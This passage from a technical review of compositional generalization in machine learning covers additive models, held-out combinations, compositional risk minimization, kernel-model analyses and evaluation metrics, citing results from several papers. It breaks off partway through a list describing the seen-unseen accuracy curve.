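If each seen output has an independent error of typical size e, this sum has an error of about 3e. With one row plus one column, every path uses at most three cells, so the error is about 1.7e.

### From outputs to probabilities

Pictures are not sums of a red part and a square part, so one may doubt that any of this applies to them. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend the argument to a less restrictive kind of additivity. In their model, the probability of a picture x given a combination z = (z₁, …, z_m) is

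p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

Each E is an "energy", a number that is low if the picture fits the value and high if it doesn't. Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum is now in the logarithm of the probability, so a picture counts as a likely red square if it fits both "red" and "square". Each energy can be a complicated function of the picture.

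Their running example is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures that show waterbirds or landbirds in front of water or land. Training covers three of the four groups and leaves out waterbirds on land. Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a list of four digits, which stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land, with a 1 for each value that applies. The missing group is then an alternating sum of the three seen ones:

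| Sign | Group | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| − | landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| + | waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| = | waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the probabilities, this means that p(x | waterbird, land) is proportional to

p(x | landbird, land) · p(x | waterbird, water) / p(x | landbird, water).

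A simpler case makes it easier to see why this works. Mahajan and colleagues place four round clouds of points in a plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and leave the last one out of training. The same alternating sum correctly puts the centre of the missing cloud at (−1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (−1, −1).

Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all combinations reachable in this way the discrete affine hull of the training set. A combination belongs to it if its list of digits is a weighted sum of the lists of training combinations, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. They prove that if the true and the learned distribution both have the additive form above and agree on every training combination, they also agree on every combination in the hull. On each training combination, the true and learned energies can differ only by a constant that doesn't depend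 on the picture. The weighted sums then also differ only by a constant, which Z absorbs. A classifier also needs a correction, which they derive, because unseen combinations had zero frequency in training.

With two factors, the hull contains every combination whose values lie in the same connected part, so the condition is the same as for simple sums. Mahajan and colleagues note that Dong and Ma had already studied additive functions of this kind in 2022.

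They also describe their result as sharp and write that "it is not possible to generalize beyond discrete affine hull", but they prove something weaker. For any combination outside the hull, they construct a model that has the additive form, fits all training groups exactly and is wrong on that combination. To do this, they add an amount to the energies of one factor within a connected part and subtract it from those of the other, like the shift by 1 above. So the training data and the additive form don't guarantee a correct answer outside the hull. Other models that fit the data just as well are correct there, and a network might learn one of them. A success outside the hull would therefore not contradict the theorem, but it would need another explanation, such as pretraining.

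### More factors and other kinds of structure

With three or more factors, it isn't enough for the values to be connected through shared training examples. Suppose training contains small red shapes on the left, large red shapes on the right and small blue shapes on the left. Small and left occur with both colours, and red occurs with both sizes, so there is a path between any two values. But small always occurs with left and large with right, so we can't infer anything about small shapes on the right. The definition of the hull excludes a small red shape on the right, because no weighted sum of the three training lists gives the list for that shape.

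The training set can still be small. With m factors of d values each, the smallest training set whose hull contains every combination has m(d − 1) + 1 combinations. For five factors with ten values each, that is 46 out of 100,000. If the experimenter draws combinations at random, a bound by Mahajan and colleagues gives about 1,660 draws, less than 2% of the grid, for a 90% chance that the hull contains every combination. For two factors with ten values each, the same bound exceeds the 100 cells in the grid, so it is not useful for small grids.

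Similar conditions appear in other fields. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies how to predict the effects of new interventions on a system, assuming that interventions add up in some hidden set of variables. It proves that the effect of a new intervention is determined if its difference from a reference intervention is a weighted sum of the differences already observed. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a more general formulation. Two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on an unseen condition exactly when certain equations relating the models also hold there.

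All these results depend on what the model adds up. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse tasks in which a cue sets the context for two other features. Suppose training has shown the cue with each feature separately, but never with both at once. The correct answer can still be a sum of two contributions familiar from training, one for each pairing of the cue with a feature.

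In another version of the task, two different cues mean the same thing, and training leaves out some features with one of them. A model that had learned the cues were interchangeable could fill in the missing cases. A model that only adds up a contribution from each cue-feature pair can't, because it has no contribution for a pair that never occurred in training. Connectedness is therefore an exact condition only for additive models. A model that can learn further structure may need fewer training combinations, and more will be needed if particular combinations have their own effects.

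### Are two combinations per value enough?

Uselis and colleagues prove a proposition that seems to make the requirement very simple. It concerns a network's features, the numbers the network computes from a picture before it gives its answer. Suppose the features for a combination are the sum of one vector per value (an additive model), and the 2n vectors differ enough to span 2n − 1 dimensions together. Two combinations per value are then enough to train a linear classifier that labels all n(n − 2) unseen combinations correctly.

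Their proof averages the features within each seen combination, subtracts the overall mean, solves a system of equations for the individual value vectors, and builds the classifier from these vectors. The equations are for diagonals 0 and 1, which connect all values in a ring. But the proposition and its algorithm require only that each value occur in two combinations. Diagonals 0 and 5 meet this condition, yet the conclusion fails for them.

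Li's garments and digits show why. With diagonals 0 and 5, garments 0 and 5 both occur with digits 0 and 5, so the training pictures show how the features change when only the garment changes from 0 to 5. They don't show this for a change from garment 0 to garment 1, because the digit always changes too. Part of the difference in features could therefore come from either the garment or the digit. A classifier that attributes that part to the wrong factor still gets every training picture right, but it can fail on garment 0 with digit 1.

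Counting equations gives the same result. A ten-by-ten grid has twenty unknown vectors, and either pair of diagonals gives twenty equations. For diagonals 0 and 1, only nineteen of these are independent, not twenty as stated in the proof, because the alternating sum around the ring is always zero. This error is harmless because the centred vectors of each factor sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation. For diagonals 0 and 5, only fifteen equations are independent, and centring raises the number to just sixteen of the twenty needed. The proposition is correct if the training combinations are also required to form a connected grid.

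The assumption about the features is a bigger restriction in practice. Uselis and colleagues tested it on large pretrained image models by estimating the value vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify the remaining combinations. On every image collection, the best model got above 90% on at least one factor, often colour or background, but no model came close to perfect accuracy throughout. They also note that the vectors can't all be independent if there are too many values for the size of the feature space. Two combinations per value may be enough to use additive features that a model already has, but the networks they trained from scratch developed nearly additive features only when most combinations were in the training set.

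### Values that occur rarely or in one context

Even in a connected grid, a value may appear in only one training cell. In Li's split with one nearly empty row, garment 9 occurs in training only with digit 0. An additive model can still infer the other nine combinations with garment 9 because the grid is connected, but all nine inferences depend on that one cell.

On these nine combinations, the networks' exact-match accuracy was 20.9% with a separate network for each factor (standard deviation 13.3 points between runs) and 1.4% with hidden layers shared between the factors. On Li's five-diagonal split, where every value occurs in five training cells, accuracy was 41.6% and 9.2% for the same kinds of network. Accuracy was much lower with the nearly empty row even though training covered 91% of the grid instead of 50%.

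There are two likely reasons. If all training cells are equally common, garment 9 appears in only about 1% of the training images, compared with 11% for each of the other garments, so the networks have far fewer examples of it to learn from. Garment 9 also appears only with digit 0, so a network can learn to answer "digit 0" whenever it detects garment 9, which works throughout training but is always wrong in the test.

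Li's experiment can't separate the two explanations. One way to separate them is to put ten times as many images into the single cell, so that garment 9 is about as common as the others but still has only one partner.

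## What the empty cells teach the model

Every hold-out that leaves out combinations makes the factors statistically dependent in the training data, so the value of one factor carries information about the other. This happens even in a diagonal design, where every value is equally common. A garment that only ever appears with one digit is an extreme case.

### Balanced values, dependent factors

In the small grid with diagonal 0 held out, a third of all training pictures show squares, but none of the red ones do. Half of the red pictures show circles and half show triangles. A model that uses only the colour can therefore predict the shape correctly half the time in training, instead of a third. The same predictions are always wrong on the held-out red squares, blue circles and green triangles.

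Mutual information measures how much one factor reveals about another:

I = Σ p(i, j) · log₂( p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) )

Here p(i, j) is the share of training inputs in cell (i, j), p(i) is the share with value i of the first factor, and p(j) is the share with value j of the second. The sum over all training cells is 0 if the factors are independent, and 1 bit if knowing one factor halves the number of equally likely options for the other.

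In an even diagonal design, each of the nk training cells has a share of 1/(nk), and each value has a share of 1/n. The logarithm is then the same in every term, log₂(n²/(nk)), and the shares add up to 1. This leaves

I = log₂(n/k).

| Diagonal design | Correct guesses from the other factor alone, in training | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10, k = 9 | 11% | 0.15 bits |
| n = 3, k = 2 | 50% | 0.58 bits |
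| n = 10, k = 5 | 20% | 1 bit |
| n = 10, k = 2 | 50% | 2.32 bits |
| n = 10, k = 1 | 100% | 3.32 bits |

Li's grid has 1 bit of mutual information, because each garment rules out half of the digits.

The formula depends only on coverage. Diagonals 0 to 4 and diagonals 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 both give 1 bit, but only the first set connects the grid. Mutual information therefore can't replace the check for connectedness.

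Other designs can make the factors much less dependent at nearly the same coverage. In a ten-by-ten grid, one row plus one column covers 19 cells and gives 0.75 bits of mutual information between the factors, while diagonals 0 and 1 cover 20 cells and give 2.32 bits. An experimenter who wants a small training set therefore has to choose between equally common values and weakly dependent factors.

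Pooling several data sets can also create dependence, even when nobody holds anything out. Two properties may vary independently within each set, but if the sets cover different values, the properties are correlated in the pool. For example, the two five-by-five blocks from the discussion of divergence have 0 bits of dependence each and 1 bit when pooled. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the dependence created by pooling, and this bound falls towards zero as the sets overlap more.

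### When the best training answer is wrong

Suppose a picture is blurred but clearly red. Judging by the outline alone, the shape is a square with probability 0.6, a circle with probability 0.25 and a triangle with probability 0.15. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each probability by how common that shape is among red pictures, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
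|---|---|---|---|
| evidence from the outline | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| share of red training pictures | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| product | 0 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| rescaled | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Red squares never appear in training, so the best answer there for a red shape with an unclear outline is "circle". That answer is wrong if the picture comes from the unseen combinations, because it then shows a red square. A sharper outline wouldn't change the result, because the evidence for a square is multiplied by the frequency of red squares in training, which is zero.

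We can also calculate how much a model gains by using the colour. Suppose that, with the blur, the visible outline matches the true shape 60% of the time and each of the other two shapes 20% of the time. A model that uses only the outline is right 60% of the time on every combination.

A model that also uses colour gives the same answers as one that uses only shape when a red picture looks like a circle or a triangle. When a red picture looks like a square, it guesses between circle and triangle. This happens with 20% of the red pictures in training, and half of the guesses are right, so accuracy on red pictures rises from 60% to 70%. Because the model never answers "square" for a red picture, its accuracy on red squares is 0%, while random guessing would get a third right. No other model would do better on new pictures of the combinations seen in training, so a model can score below chance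 on an unseen combination because it has learned the training data correctly.

The gain from using colour shrinks as the pictures get clearer. If the outline matches the true shape 98% of the time, using colour raises training accuracy only to 98.5%. Most grid experiments use clear pictures, so a network could ignore the other factor and lose almost no accuracy. The Bayes argument shows that using it is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why networks so often do so when it improves accuracy so little.

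### Putting the missing combinations back

If all nine combinations will be equally common in the test, the red picture is easy to correct. We replace the shares 0, 0.5 and 0.5 with a third each, and "square" comes out at 0.6. Mahajan and colleagues turn this idea into a method for trained classifiers, which they call compositional risk minimization. It relies on the additive energies that they also use for their theorem on which combinations a model can infer. The method has three steps:

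1. Train a classifier that computes an energy for every value, low if the picture fits the value. The score of a combination is minus the sum of its energies, plus the logarithm of its frequency in training, minus a learned offset. Only seen combinations compete with each other.
2. After training, replace the training frequencies with equal frequencies for all combinations, including the unseen ones.
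3. Compute new offsets for all combinations, because training could only fit offsets for the seen ones.

The offset has to make up for the fact that some combinations have low energies on many pictures. Its correct value is the logarithm of the constant Z(z) in the additive model, which is a sum over all possible pictures. Nobody can compute that sum directly, but an average over the training pictures can stand in for it:

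B*(z) = log of the average of exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / D(x)

D(x) is the sum of the exponentials of the training scores for all seen combinations. Up to a factor that cancels, it estimates how common picture x is in training. Dividing by it gives rare pictures more weight, which corrects for the training set's uneven sampling of the space of pictures. The calculation needs no picture of the unseen combination.

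The four round clouds of points from the previous section show the effect. The cloud at (−1, −1) is missing from training. At its centre, a classifier that fits the training distribution perfectly gives a probability of 0.47 to each of the two neighbouring clouds and 0.06 to the one at (1, 1), so its most probable combination has one factor right and one wrong. Predicting each factor separately gets both wrong, because the value +1 has a total probability of 0.53 for either factor. If all four clouds were equally frequent, a perfect classifier would give the correct combination a probability of 0.78 at that point.

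Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on collections of real images and texts. Each collection has a class to predict and a second property that correlates with the class. They removed one combination of class and property at a time from the training and validation data, fine-tuned a pretrained network on the rest and tested it on all combinations. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. A prediction only has to get the class right. The table gives the scores as percentages, and every results column except the first is averaged over all choices of the removed combination.

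| Collection (class; second property) | Ordinary training, nothing removed | Ordinary training | Best of six other methods | Compositional risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird; background) | 62.3 | 43.0 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| CelebA (blond or not; gender) | 52.0 | 39.0 | 67.8 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog; indoors or outdoors) | 63.0 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences; negation words) | 68.0 | 7.5 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
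| CivilComments (toxic or not; group mentioned) | 61.0 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 |

On NICO++, a sixth collection with 360 combinations, the method scored 40.3% and the best alternative 37.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

The clearest example of what an empty cell can do comes from MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version left contradictions without negation words out of the training data, so any training pair without such words was not a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ordinary training and 63.5% with compositional risk minimization. The 0.0% fits the Bayes example, since guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time.

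When the method used equal frequencies but kept the old offsets instead of the new ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA. The method needs labels for both factors in the training data, which many real datasets lack. Because the networks were pretrained, they may have seen the removed combinations before fine-tuning.

### Why clear pictures don't solve the problem

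Networks also fail on clear pictures, where ignoring the other factor would cost them little. A possible reason comes from Lippl and Stachenfeld, in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* They analyse kernel models, which compare a new input x with every training input xₜ:

f(x) = Σ aₜ · K(x, xₜ)

K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights aₜ. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many factor values the inputs share. Very wide networks behave much like kernel models under certain conditions, so the theory is a simplified account of how networks learn.

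With two factors, we can sort the terms of the sum by what each training input shares with the combination (i, j):

f(i, j) = c + rᵢ + sⱼ + wᵢⱼ

Every training input contributes to c. Inputs with value i of the first factor also contribute to rᵢ, inputs with value j of the second contribute to sⱼ, and only inputs with both values contribute to wᵢⱼ. The wᵢⱼ terms let the model fit any training set, even one without a pattern. But no training input has both values of an unseen combination, so its wᵢⱼ is zero and the model's output for it is additive, c + rᵢ + sⱼ.

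With three or more factors, the sum can also include terms for parts of a combination. If training has shown a red square on the left but never on the right, a red square on the right still gets the term for "red square". Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It limits which tasks a kernel model can generalize on but doesn't guarantee success on the others. They describe two ways training can still go wrong.

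#### The memorization leak

Many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Training by small steps from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads each output over all available terms. The result is the memorization leak, in which part of the output ends up in wᵢⱼ, the term for the exact combination, and is missing when the combination is new.

The size of this effect depends on S, the share of the model's representation that encodes each factor's value on its own. With two factors, the remaining share, 1 − 2S, encodes the exact combination, so at S = 0.5 nothing in the representation is specific to a combination.

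Lippl and Stachenfeld work out the leak for a task where each value stands for a hidden number and the model has to output the sum of two numbers. Training contains p full rows and p full columns of the grid. If the numbers average zero, both overall and in the chosen rows and columns, every prediction for an unseen pair is the correct sum multiplied by

slope = p · S / (1 + (p − 2) · S).

If S = 0.4, the slope with one row and one column is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With three of each, it is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. If the correct answer for an unseen pair is 7, the model outputs about 4.7 in the first case and 6 in the second.

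Writing the denominator as p · S + (1 − 2S) helps to explain the formula. A value outside the chosen rows and columns occurs with p partners in training. Its own term helps with all p pairs, while the term for an exact combination helps with only one. More partners therefore shift more of the output to the terms that transfer to new combinations. The formula doesn't cover diagonals, but the same reasoning should apply. It is also consistent with what Sethi and colleagues found for image generators, which reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs of colour and shape in every setting where shapes had at least six training colours on average.

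A leak alone does not necessarily cause classification errors. Shrinking all scores by the same factor does not change which one is highest, although it makes the answer less certain.

#### The shortcut bias

Hold-outs can create shortcuts, which are rules that work for many training examples but aren't the intended ones. In the smallest case, two factors each take the values −1 and +1. The correct answer is the value of the first factor, and (+1, +1) is held out of training. A model that outputs the opposite of the second factor would be right on two of the three training cells and wrong on the held-out cell.

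For this case, Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the model's margin, which is its output times the correct answer. The margin is 1 on all training examples. On the missing cell it is 2S²/(1 − 2S²), which equals 1 at S = 0.5, 0.47 at S = 0.4 and 0.09 at S = 0.2. The model's answer is right at all three values, but at S = 0.2 a little noise could reverse it.

Shortcuts hurt generalization more in the previous section's task with a context and two features. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second does in context 2. Each feature has six values, three signaling answer A and three signaling answer B. The test uses the nine of 36 possible value pairs in which the first feature signals B and the second signals A. The hardest version leaves all nine out of training.

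This leaves 27 pairs for training. The first feature signals A in 18 of them, so "A" is right two thirds of the time in context 1. Likewise, "B" is right two thirds of the time in context 2. A model can therefore get 67% of the training data right by using only the context, and memorize the rest. This context rule gives the wrong answer on every held-out input.

| Feature pairs left out | Training accuracy of the context alone |
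|---|---|
| 1 of 36 | 51% |
| 4 of 36 | 56% |
| 9 of 36 | 67% |

Each kernel model got either 100% or 0% of the held-out inputs right in a given version. Only models that strongly encode pairs of values succeeded when nine pairs were missing, but a much wider range succeeded when one or four were missing. Small choices, such as the number of layers, could change a model's score from 100% to 0% on the same data.

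### The same failures in deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained deep networks on versions of these tasks made from real images. They used convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and ResNets and Vision Transformers on small colour photographs. For the addition task, each input combined two images, and each image class stood for a hidden number. They assigned the numbers to classes at random in each run, so similarities between particular classes couldn't explain the results.

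All three kinds of network showed signs of the leak. Their average predictions for unseen pairs, plotted against the correct sums, lay near a straight line with a slope below 1. The slope rose when training contained more rows and columns, as the formula predicts. It also rose when the two images were further apart, though only slightly for the Vision Transformers. This effect of distance fits the theory too, because exact combinations had a larger share of the convolutional networks' representation when the images were closer together.

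On the context task, all three kinds of network scored above chance with one or four feature pairs missing, and below chance with all nine missing. The convolutional networks relied heavily on the context, as the shortcut explanation requires. When the digits lay on top of each other, these networks' accuracy on the hardest version rose from below chance to about chance. This is hardly an improvement in ability, because they did worse on the easier versions.

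The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, which a kernel model doesn't allow for, and the networks' slopes didn't match the formula exactly. A further test on representations from existing image models didn't find the expected link between S and the error.

Networks that learn new features can also do things that kernel models can't. For example, simple networks of this kind inferred A = C after training on A = B and B = C. But they still took the shortcut on the hardest context task, so learning features doesn't by itself remove the bias.

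### Varying the dependence

If gaps in the data cause the failures, changing the data should reduce them, even with the same network. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a transformer trained on 75,000 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects each. The model received a picture and a text description with some words missing, and had to fill in properties such as an object's shape.

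The shapes were cubes, cylinders and spheres. Cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some colours during training and in the remaining colours in the test. Spheres appeared in all colours. The researchers varied the number of colours from 8 to 216 and measured accuracy on cubes and cylinders.

| Colours in training | Shape accuracy, seen combinations | Shape accuracy, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
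| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

With eight colours, the model was almost always wrong about the shape in unseen combinations, although guessing would be right a third of the time. It could recognize the shapes, since accuracy on seen combinations was nearly perfect. Colour accuracy fell less, from 94.1% to 50.5%. Del Río and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can identify a colour from a single image patch but needs several to identify a shape.

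With eight colours, adding more training pictures slightly lowered shape accuracy on unseen combinations, from 2.1% with an eighth of the training set to 0.6% with all of it. With 216 colours, accuracy was 81.0% with only a quarter of the training set. One would expect this if extra pictures mainly strengthened the link between colour and shape.

Del Río and colleagues also kept the number of colours fixed and varied the dependence by changing how many colours cubes and cylinders shared. They measured dependence by normalized mutual information, which divides the mutual information by the entropy of the factors (a measure of how varied their values are). Its correlation with shape accuracy on unseen combinations was −0.79, so models did better when the factors were less dependent. At similar levels of dependence, models trained with more colours still did better.

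The normalization makes the correlation harder to interpret. Suppose the three shapes are equally common, and every colour appears on spheres and on either cubes or cylinders. Colour then carries 0.67 bits of information about shape, whether there are 8 colours or 216. But the normalized figure is lower with 216 colours, because the entropy of colour rises from 3 to 7.75 bits. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect the number of colours rather than a weaker link between the factors.

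Del Río and colleagues favour an explanation for the effect of more colours based on the model's internal vectors. In models that generalized well, changing a cube into a cylinder shifted the vector in nearly the same direction whatever the colour. This regularity correlated with accuracy at 0.73, but the correlation doesn't show which one causes the other. The experiments don't support another explanation, that with more colours the model runs out of room to memorize every pair. With eight colours, smaller models did no better on unseen shapes, and with 216 colours, larger models did better on both seen and unseen combinations.

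Two other changes to the data helped in some cases. With 64 colours, limiting each picture to three colours raised shape accuracy on unseen combinations from 48.5% to 63.3%, but lowered colour accuracy on them from 73.0% to 58.7%. Randomly shifting the hue of whole pictures raised shape accuracy to as much as 63.8% and lowered colour accuracy by less. With eight colours, neither change helped, and accuracy stayed below 1%.

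### Should a learner ignore the gap?

One may object that a good learner should ignore such gaps, because colour and shape are separate properties and someone who has never seen a red square can easily recognize one. On this view, a model that answers "circle" has learned an accident of the data set, and calling its answer statistically correct only excuses the failure.

In a diagonal design, the training data can be overwhelming evidence that something kept the missing combination out. Suppose the training set has 600 pictures, 200 of them red, and none of the red ones shows a square. If a third of red things were squares, the chance of this would be about one in 10³⁵. A gap in natural data can be much weaker evidence. If a pair of properties would appear once on average in 600 pictures, it will be missing about 37% of the time by chance.

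A learner can't tell from the training data alone whether the gap will persist. In a standard pack of cards, spades are never red, so if a blurred red card looks most like a spade, the better answer is "heart". In a grid experiment, red squares are missing because the experimenter removed them, and they return in the test. A learner could receive the same training pictures in both situations, so it would need other information, such as earlier training or an assumption built into its design, to treat the gap as a rule in one and an accident in the other.

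When the shapes are blurred, using the colour gives 70% accuracy on seen combinations and 0% on unseen ones, while ignoring it gives 60% on both. If the unseen combinations never appear later, ignoring the colour lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. If all nine combinations are equally common later, using the colour gives only 47% overall. Ignoring the colour is better once more than a seventh of future pictures show unseen combinations.

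Compositional risk minimization makes this choice openly. Mahajan and colleagues assume that all combinations will be equally common, rather than learning this from the data, and call the assumption reasonable when nothing else is known. When they used the test set's actual frequencies instead on CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%.

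## What to count as correct, and what random inputs measure

A model can get an unseen combination right only if its output format lets it name that combination. The score also depends on how the experimenter counts half-right answers and which wrong answers the model can choose.

### One label per combination or one per factor

Many classifiers have one output per label and answer with the label whose output is highest. If every combination has its own label, "red circle" is a separate class with no built-in connection to "red triangle" or "blue circle". *Complexity Induction* uses this format for twelve combinations of colour and shape, two of them missing from training. With ordinary labels, a small convolutional network scored over 99% on the seen combinations and 0% on the unseen ones. This happened in every run, for both choices of the missing pair.

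No training picture shows a red circle, so training only pushes the "red circle" output down, as it does with the output for a colour that never appears. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the network failed to recognize colours and shapes.

*Complexity Induction* uses mixed labels as the remedy. The target for each picture gives the true label a weight of 1 and smaller weights to labels that share a word with it. Each smaller weight is the number of letters in the shared word divided by the total number of letters in the two labels, counting the shared word once. For "red circle" and "red triangle", that is 3/17. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A picture of a blue circle has 17% of its target on "red circle", and a picture of a red triangle has 6%. The "red circle" output therefore gets a training signal from circles and from red things.

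A further experiment shows where the problem lay. It freezes all but the last layer of a network that scored 0% on unseen combinations after ordinary training, then trains a new last layer on mixed labels.

| Unseen combination | Ordinary labels | Mixed labels | Frozen network, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle (first version) | 0% | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| yellow triangle (first version) | 0% | 56.7% | 83.8% |
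| green circle (second version) | 0% | 41.9% | 74.3% |
| blue triangle (second version) | 0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Ordinary training had thus already separated colour and shape well enough for three of the four combinations, but the output format hid this. The mixed-label figures are averages over 80 runs, in which accuracy ranged from below 10% to above 90% depending on the random starting weights. An experiment with only a few runs could therefore have given a very different average.

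Blue triangles remained hard to classify even with a new last layer. Adding copies of training pictures, each with a false label that shared a word with the true one, raised accuracy on blue triangles from 10.4% to 37.6%. Randomly chosen false labels also raised it, to 29.5%, but lowered accuracy on the other three combinations.

Mixed labels give the network extra information because they put weight on the unseen labels during training and reveal which labels share a word. The 70.8% is therefore evidence that the network could recombine colour and shape once the targets encoded how the labels were related, but not that it learned this relation by itself.

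Giving the network one output for each factor value avoids most of this trouble. Four colour outputs and three shape outputs can represent all twelve combinations, and every output is correct for some training pictures. This format also reveals how labels divide into factors, but a test of systematic generalization can reasonably provide that information. Li also uses this format, and argues that mixing the factors in the outputs would be no easier for a network.

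A third format uses models that compare pictures with text. They can score any description, including "red circle", so an unseen combination doesn't need its own output.

### Exact-match and per-factor accuracy

Exact-match accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model gets every factor right, and per-factor accuracy is the share for which it gets a given factor right. A model that always gets the colour right and the shape wrong has an average per-factor accuracy of 50% but an exact-match accuracy of 0%.

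In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) test models that watch a video and name the action and the object, such as opening a drawer. In one experiment, they trained a model on a single diagonal of a grid of four actions and four objects. On unseen combinations, it still recognized the objects well but named the correct action less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Each object had only one action in training, so the model could use the object to predict both. A network that started from random weights behaved the same way, so pretraining wasn't the cause.

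If the per-factor accuracies are a and b, exact-match accuracy can't exceed the smaller of the two, and it can't be lower than a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). Between these limits, it depends on how often errors on the two factors fall on the same inputs. If the errors are independent, exact-match accuracy is a · b.

Ahn and colleagues report the difference between exact-match accuracy and this product. The table shows two of their models: C2C on everyday videos of people handling objects and a simpler model on kitchen videos.

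| Model and combinations | Action right | Object right | Both right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2C, seen | 63.6% | 67.7% | 46.3% | 43.1% |
| C2C, unseen | 54.4% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| simpler model, seen | 59.7% | 51.1% | 36.4% | 30.5% |
| simpler model, unseen | 33.0% | 39.3% | 5.6% | 13.0% |

On unseen combinations, the simpler model got exactly one factor right in 61% of the videos and both in only 5.6%. We would expect this if the model tends to pair an object it recognizes with an action it has seen with that object. Its average per-factor accuracy of 36% does not show this pattern.

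A positive difference between exact-match accuracy and the product of the per-factor accuracies is harder to interpret. If some videos are unclear, a model will get both factors wrong on those and both right on the others, and exact-match accuracy will exceed the product even if the model has no skill at combining factors. Ahn and colleagues therefore use the difference only as a diagnostic. Exact-match accuracy is the better main score for systematic generalization, and reporting per-factor accuracies beside it shows which factor fails.

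### Which answers compete

The experimenter must also decide which combinations the model may choose from. A restricted answer set contains only the unseen combinations. An unrestricted one also contains the seen combinations, so the model can mistake an unseen combination for a seen one.

The set of allowed answers can decide the result. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested classifiers that learn 40 kinds of animal from pictures and must recognize ten others from lists of attributes. The best method got 73.4% of the new animals right when only those ten were allowed as answers, but 0.4% when all 50 were allowed. Its accuracy on the 40 familiar animals stayed at 81.0%. The test involves whole new classes rather than new combinations, but accuracy on combinations can drop in the same way.

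Restricting the allowed answers to the held-out combinations is especially misleading in a diagonal design. In the small grid with diagonal 0 held out, the only allowed answers would be red square, blue circle and green triangle. A model that recognizes colours but not shapes would score 100%, because each colour occurs in just one allowed answer. On Li's grid, with five of ten diagonals held out, a model that recognizes only the garment would guess among five allowed answers and get 20% right. With all hundred combinations allowed, it would guess among ten and get 10% right.

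Papers use "closed-world" for two different tests. *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning* (Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a test that allows only unseen pairs as answers. More recent papers use it for a test that allows all pairs that occur in the data set, seen or unseen, and call a test "open-world" if it allows every possible pair. In a diagonal design, the more recent closed-world test is the same as the open-world test, because every cell belongs to either training or test.

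Natural data can contain only a small share of the possible pairs. The kitchen videos of Ahn and colleagues have 81 actions and 216 objects, but only 7.5% of the possible pairs occur. A closed-world test considers only pairs that occur in the data set, so it can mark a model correct even when the model's first choice is wrong. If the first choice for a video of someone opening a drawer is "close window", and that pair never occurs in the data set, the test skips it and may count the second choice, "open drawer". Ahn and colleagues object that closed-world testing requires knowing in advance which pairs the test contains.

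### Adjusting the balance between seen and unseen answers

A model may rank the unseen combinations well among themselves but score them all too low, often because of how it was trained. Purushwalkam and colleagues point out that ordinary training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, lowers the scores of unseen pairs, while a method that never treats them as wrong answers can end up favouring them. When Ahn and colleagues trained over all pairs instead of only the seen ones, accuracy on unseen pairs dropped severely because most of these pairs were wrong answers throughout training.

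Chao and colleagues subtract a fixed number from the scores of all seen classes to separate ranking from overall level. Purushwalkam and colleagues apply the same idea to combinations by adding a number, the bias, to the scores of all unseen pairs.

Suppose a picture of a red square scores 5.0 for "red circle" (seen) and 4.2 for "red square" (unseen). Adding a bias above 0.8 to the unseen combination's score corrects the answer. If a picture of a red circle scores 6.0 for "red circle" and 4.5 for "red square", a bias above 1.5 makes its answer wrong, while a bias of 1 gets both pictures right.

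As the bias rises from very low to very high, accuracy on unseen combinations tends to rise and accuracy on seen ones falls. Plotting one against the other gives the seen-unseen curve, which researchers usually summarize with four numbers:

- best seen accuracy, reached when the bias rules out all unseen answers;
- best unseen accuracy, reached when it rules out all seen answers;
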